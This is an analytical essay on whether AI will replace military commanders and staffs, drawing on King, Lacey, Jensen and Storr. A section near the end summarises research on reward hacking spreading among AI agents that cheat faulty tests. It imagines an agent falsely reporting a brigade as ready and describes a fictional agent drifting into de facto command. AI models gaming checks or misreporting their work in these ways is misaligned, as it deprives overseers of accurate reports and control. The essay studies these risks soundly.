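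The same scepticism applies to King's own forecasts. He faults machine learning for being inductive, yet his claim in *Digital Targeting* that intelligence "is likely to remain the primary military function for AI" is itself an induction from one or two decades of military practice. Hume's doubts about induction apply as much to a prediction that commanders will keep their role as to a prediction that they will lose it.

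King could answer that he only asks scholars to study what has happened before they guess what will happen. That is a sensible rule for research, and his cases are valuable because he followed it, but it doesn't favour either side of the argument about automating command. Armies have so far kept people in command, but AI has also improved quickly, and Hume gives no reason to trust the first trend more than the second. King therefore has to rely on his argument about judgement and machines, and the part about machines is becoming outdated.

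### Lacey's argument from speed

The military historian James Lacey thinks that speed will take decisions away from humans. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030. He argues that armies will lose if they insist on keeping people "in the loop", approving each action, or "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene.

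His evidence from current wars is about targeting. He reports that the Pentagon's Maven system made targeting five times faster and that adding Anthropic's model Claude made it ten times faster again. He credits this speed with making possible a 38-day campaign against Iran that included more than 13,000 strikes, about 340 a day. The rest of his case relies on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. He takes the forecasts of AI company leaders, doubles the longest, and estimates that it will arrive by 2035 at the latest.

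Judging from his published views, King would probably reply that striking targets faster is different from deciding what a war is for, and that faster strikes can make a war slower. He argues in the 2025 book that when each side can see and hit whatever moves, troops can advance only after a long contest to destroy the other side's sensors and guns. His example is Bakhmut in Ukraine, where the fighting lasted from July 2022 to May 2023, and he thinks future wars may become "a long, slow struggle for small pieces of terrain". A general in such a campaign has time to think. King also said in his interview for Intelligence Squared that armies use new technology to attempt more complicated operations, which would keep human decisions in demand.

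This reply works well for campaigns like the one in Ukraine. It is weaker for the opening hours of a war fought with missiles and aircraft, which is closer to the case Lacey stresses. Those hours can settle a great deal before a slower campaign begins. A missile can arrive before a headquarters has time to discuss it, and King himself notes that armed forces have used automated weapons such as the Aegis and Patriot defence systems for years.

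Lacey also leaves people more to do than his title suggests. He wants officers to understand war as deeply as they can, and he expects the commander's intent to be decisive even when machines do the fighting. In King's terms, Lacey would hand mission management to machines, at least early in a war, and leave mission definition with people. The dates of their forecasts also hardly conflict, since King's ends at about the time Lacey's begins.

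### Ability, responsibility and permission

King's conclusion conflates three questions that could have different answers: whether a machine could decide well, whether it could be responsible for the decision, and whether armies will let it decide.

Whether AI can exercise a commander's judgement depends on evidence, and the answer may change with each generation of AI. *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI* is more pessimistic than King, arguing that AI cannot reliably even complement human judgement in command. The planning and mapping tools in King's book weaken such a broad claim, although they don't show that AI could take over from commanders.

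Software cannot be held responsible for its decisions, however good they are. Even if it chose the better time to cross the river in 99 cases out of 100, no court could try it for the hundredth. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an article for War on the Rocks, Nichols (2026) points out that a person placed under orders becomes answerable but an AI agent does not, and concludes that commanders must take responsibility for every authority and risk involved in using one. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the legal test is also still a human one, based on what a reasonable commander would do to distinguish military targets from civilians, keep civilian harm proportionate and take precautions.

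This supports King more firmly than his account of the technology does, because better software would not change it. But it shows only that a person must answer for the decision, not that a person must make it. Generals already answer for decisions that colonels make on their behalf. In a Jacobin review, Kalpouzos warns that armies can keep just enough procedural human control to deflect responsibility. A general who formally answered for thousands of machine decisions without understanding them would be an example. Alnajar complains that King barely touches on accountability or the laws of war. This omission weakens King's case where it could be strongest.

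King, who studies institutions, thinks advanced militaries are unlikely to hand strategic decisions to machines. Roy reports a reason that has little to do with intelligence: a commander has to judge the political consequences of a strike, negotiate with diplomats and persuade superiors. Software could draft the arguments, but an ally would still want a promise from somebody with the authority to keep it.

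Some officers who want more speed also want to keep human control. In Prosthetic Gods' *War at Machine-Speed*, the US Army intelligence officer Michael Brodka argues that American targeting doctrine is too slow for the war that China and Russia are preparing to fight. He would still keep a person on the loop. White's reasons for restraint are practical: an enemy can deceive a system that acts on predictions, and the reactions of two opposing systems could escalate into a crisis that neither government wanted. An army that feared losing the first hours of a war might still hand decisions to machines before the machines could make them well.

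## Whether AI will replace the staff around the commander

King's theory of collective command creates a difficulty for his view of AI. If generals share command with their staff, as King argues, then software that takes over staff work takes over part of command, even if the general stays. King can't easily reply that staff work is only support, because he used decision points as evidence that it is more than that.

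Doing a task is different from holding authority. In the 3rd Division's planned assault on a city, a colonel who launches the assault because the facts meet the agreed criteria is using authority that the general has delegated. The colonel can also hold back, or wake the general if something looks wrong. Software that checks whether the division's units are in position does a captain's job, but nobody has authorized it to launch the assault. On this view, AI could do most of the staff's work without holding any command authority, and the general would still answer for the result.

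This works for deputies and the chief of the operations centre, who hold delegated authority. It works less well for planners, who influence decisions mainly by choosing what the general will consider. If software both wrote and answered the ten yes-or-no questions for the assault, the colonel would keep all the delegated authority but have very little left to decide.

King's theory also leaves room for AI to make command more individual again, without any machine being in command. If generals share decisions because one person can't make them all, software that did much of the coordination might let a general take some of them back. Command would then be closer to that of Montgomery and his few brigade commanders than to that of Carter's headquarters in Kandahar.

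### Jensen's forecast of smaller headquarters

Benjamin Jensen, a professor at Marine Corps University and a US Army reserve officer, expects AI to shrink the staff. He made the case in August 2025 in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*. He argues that armies still divide the staff much as Napoleon did, and that they added more people to the same structure as war spread into the air, space and information. In his view, each addition now helps less and makes coordination harder.

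Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit. Jensen's article includes a satellite image of an American brigade training in California, in which the command posts' electronic emissions show up as bright red patches. He also points to the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine, where static Russian headquarters became targets for artillery, missiles and drones.

Jensen would give routine staff work to AI agents, which would read doctrine, draft plans and propose courses of action. A smaller group of officers would spend the time saved on "what if" questions. He expects "the end of traditional staff roles", but he keeps a person in the loop. He therefore agrees with King about the commander but not about the staff.

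With Matthew Strohmeyer, Jensen compared three designs for such a staff at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. As Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), describe them, the designs differ mainly in what the remaining people do:

- The Networked Staff keeps the usual sections, such as intelligence and logistics, but each has only a few officers, who review the work of its AI agent.
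- The Relational Staff replaces the sections with clusters of agents that produce competing plans, and the commander chooses among them.
- The Adaptive Staff has a small group of officers working with a planning agent, while other agents keep revising the plan as conditions change.

The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a library of more than 200 texts, including Chinese military doctrine, and asked how each staff design would cope with a Chinese blockade, a campaign of missile strikes and a landing. The Adaptive Staff had the highest average score, 4.39, against 3.90 for the Relational Staff and 3.59 for the Networked Staff. Experienced officers discussed the models' answers in three workshops of about ten officers each.

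This is weak evidence that any of the designs would work. The models rated descriptions of headquarters that nobody had built, and the scores compare the new designs only with one another, not with an existing staff. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative". Jensen's article is less careful and reports that the Adaptive Staff outperformed the alternatives in each case, although Claude strongly favoured the Relational Staff against a landing. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which makes the Donovan software that the team used. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but Scale AI would benefit if armies rebuilt their staffs around agents.

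The Relational Staff is the design most relevant to King's theory, because it would largely undo collective command. One commander, perhaps with a few aides, would choose among plans that no staff officer had written. Jensen and Strohmeyer recognise that it fails if the commander lacks the experience to ask the right questions. They also see an advantage in having people make the decisions early in a blockade, when an officer's restraint might prevent a wider war.

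Tests with real staffs are fewer and narrower. The British Army's 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used automation to make parts of its planning process ten times faster, according to an army officer whom Balis and O'Neill interviewed for a 2022 study. This doesn't show that the resulting plans were as good or that the brigade needed fewer people. Wilcox and Metcalf think it is too early to reorganise staffs around agents. They cite an exercise with US Army Northern Command officers in which language models were unreliable at calculating, reasoning about geography and remembering long exchanges. Agents that can run code and keep files have since reduced the problems with calculation and memory.

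The tools staffs have may lag well behind the best agents. The Washington Times (2026) reported in January that two Scale AI executives thought existing tools mainly helped "clever junior staffers" summarise emails and draft memos. No experiment has yet compared how a small staff with agents and a full conventional staff perform against the same enemy. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend a programme of wargames along these lines.

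### Storr's case for fewer officers

Jim Storr, who spent 25 years as a British infantry officer, wants smaller headquarters whether or not they use AI. He thinks a staff has an optimum size. More people can divide the work, but they also have to brief one another, and beyond some point the briefing takes more time than dividing the work saves. In *Ten Years Observing Command And Control*, Storr (2015) judged that Western headquarters were far past that point and that many had more than doubled in size since about 2003.

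The 40 people in the 1944 divisional headquarters King describes form 780 possible pairs, while the 400 in a large American one today form 79,800. Ten times the staff therefore has about a hundred times as many possible conversations. Most of those pairs never need to talk, but if even a small share do, much of the added labour goes into coordination.

Storr gives examples of staff effort that changed little or nothing. A headquarters in Baghdad took six days to organise the briefings at which a brigadier general would approve a community project. On the fifth day, somebody noticed that a militia was already doing the same thing, and the staff had to scrap the plan. In Afghanistan, the chief planner of one coalition headquarters issued up to ten short orders a day, but only about one in 15 changed even a single infantry section's task.

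These anecdotes come from one observer with firm opinions, but others also doubt the value of a large headquarters. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre describes researchers trying to explain why larger and more complex headquarters had shown no improvement in performance.

Storr's argument challenges King more deeply than Jensen's does. King argues that staffs grew because operations became more complex. In *Command and Control (C2) Within the Land Component*, Storr (2000) asked how much more complex modern war really is. If headquarters create much of their own complexity, then collective command is partly a way of coping with unnecessary work. Storr would get rid of synchronisation matrices, the spreadsheets on which King's account of decision points depends, and he thinks that a plan is too complicated if the staff have to wargame it. King and Storr may be describing the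 same headquarters, but Storr sees a fault where King sees an adaptation.

Storr also gives a reason to doubt that AI will shrink staffs. In his experience, headquarters grew to support digital technology that should have let fewer people do the same work. Orders became longer because staff could paste in text from higher headquarters instead of condensing it. During the Falklands War, by contrast, British staff had to send messages in Morse code, so they thought hard about what subordinates needed to know. Language models make long documents even easier to produce. In *The Changing Character of Command*, a paper for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Storr proposes that skilled individuals do more of the planning and that headquarters issue short orders.

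King, by contrast, expects headquarters to gain civilian technologists. Jensen could still be right if the technologists replace a larger number of planners. But King doesn't report that the rest of the staff at XVIII Airborne Corps shrank to offset its data cell and contractors.

Balis and O'Neill expect smaller headquarters, but not as small as the technology would allow. An army needs spare people because the enemy will try to kill some of them and jam or deceive their software. Faster planning may also become continuous, so a headquarters would need enough people to take turns sleeping. One solution they describe is to put small, dispersed headquarters near the fighting and keep other staff in protected places further back. This could make the forward posts harder to hit even if the total number of people did not fall.

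That arrangement needs communications that the enemy can attack. An article on The Cove points out that signals from a data link between a forward commander and an AI agent could reveal the commander's position. An agent running on a computer in the commander's vehicle would not need the link, but it would need power and processing capacity that armoured vehicles can rarely spare. Smaller headquarters are therefore safer only if their software works with poor connections.

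### How officers come to rely on the software

Even if officers keep their posts and authority, automation bias may stop them from using that authority independently. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, writing in November 2026, cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when they were demonstrably wrong. It is unclear how far this applies to a headquarters with a day to examine a plan.

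The US Army War College game in which players overlooked a plan's resource limits is a small military example. The organisers had initially discouraged the team from using the software because of problems in an earlier experiment. After the players found the error, one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are more concerned about the long term, because commanders lose some of the practice that forms their judgement each time they leave a decision to software. The two also warn that if many headquarters use similar models, officers may all miss the same surprise, and that if designers build political choices into the software, such as how to weigh civilian harm against speed, commanders may apply those choices without noticing them.

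The argument about practice is plausible, partly because something similar happens without AI. Storr observed that when headquarters put lieutenant colonels over majors and captains, the junior officers have less responsibility and are less experienced when they are promoted. An agent that does the captain's work could have the same effect. Balis and O'Neill therefore say that smaller headquarters should keep posts in which future commanders can learn. But Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's argument omits the possibility that officers may also learn from software that lets them fight a hundred simulated battles. What officers learn depends on whether they make their own plan before they see the machine's.

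The Cove article describes a fictional case in which the staff lose influence without anyone intending it. An AI agent has trained beside a battlegroup commander for years, while the intelligence officer is a young captain who arrived a few weeks ago. When they disagree about the enemy, the commander will probably trust the agent. Over time the staff's advice will matter less, until the collective is reduced to the commander and the agent. If the commander then dies and an inexperienced successor defers to the agent, the agent is effectively in command.

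Interviews with British practitioners also suggest that a headquarters may work quite differently even if AI does not replace the general. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on the literature and on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. The researchers found problems with the limits of the technology, legal accountability and the involvement of private companies. They expect AI to bring greater agility and visibility, but also to change command posts and soldiers' sense of their profession. They do not expect these changes to be linear.

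Balis and O'Neill wrote *Trust in AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is not enough, and they separate five things that people have to trust: the decision to use AI for a task, its data, how it processes them, its outputs, and the organisation around it. They think the last is the hardest, because an army that keeps its old structure will only digitise its old habits. They propose that armies keep checking whether a system deserves trust, as air forces keep checking that aircraft are fit to fly.

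In one of their examples, French Army paratroopers distrusted a machine that packed parachutes until the army made the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those it had packed. A commander can't test a battle plan as directly, but the person who vouches for the software can still share some of the risk.

### Agents that copy one another

Jensen and Strohmeyer's designs rely partly on agents to challenge other agents' plans. These challenges help only if the agents make different mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among AI agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking its instructions.

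In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about a faulty test.

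In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat themselves. The agents could still see the rejected methods in the shared record.

This evidence is indirect. The agents were writing code, not planning battles, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. But a headquarters also has tests that an agent could pass dishonestly. An agent asked to report whether a brigade was ready might find a way to record "yes" when it wasn't, and other agents might copy it. Officers should therefore be wary of treating agreement among agents as independent confirmation, especially if the agents have read one another's work.

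### How to tell support from replacement

A useful measure of whether officers are still making decisions is how often they change or reject a plan that software proposes, and how long they take to do it. Job titles and formal authority won't show this. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's proposed command records, which would log automation bias, could help supply data on these changes and rejections.

The rejection rate can mislead, however. Suppose two headquarters each receive 100 plans from the same software, and ten of each 100 contain a serious fault. Officers in the first reject nine faulty plans and one good one, while officers in the second reject one faulty plan and nine good ones. Both groups reject 10 per cent of the plans, but only the first is checking effectively. Exercise organisers could measure the difference by planting the faults themselves.

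Officers still decide what should count if they write the criteria for a decision point and software checks the facts. But if software proposes the criteria and officers almost never change them, it has taken over some of the staff's most important work. Wilcox and Metcalf insist that a person must brief the plan and own its consequences. This suggests another sign that software has taken over, which is that the officer briefing the plan can't explain why it rejects an obvious alternative.

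Armies could also switch the agents off in the middle of an exercise, as an enemy might. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want headquarters to keep a way of working without the software. If the staff slows down but still produces a sound order, it has been using AI as support. If the officers can't continue, the software has in practice replaced them, even though they all still hold their posts.
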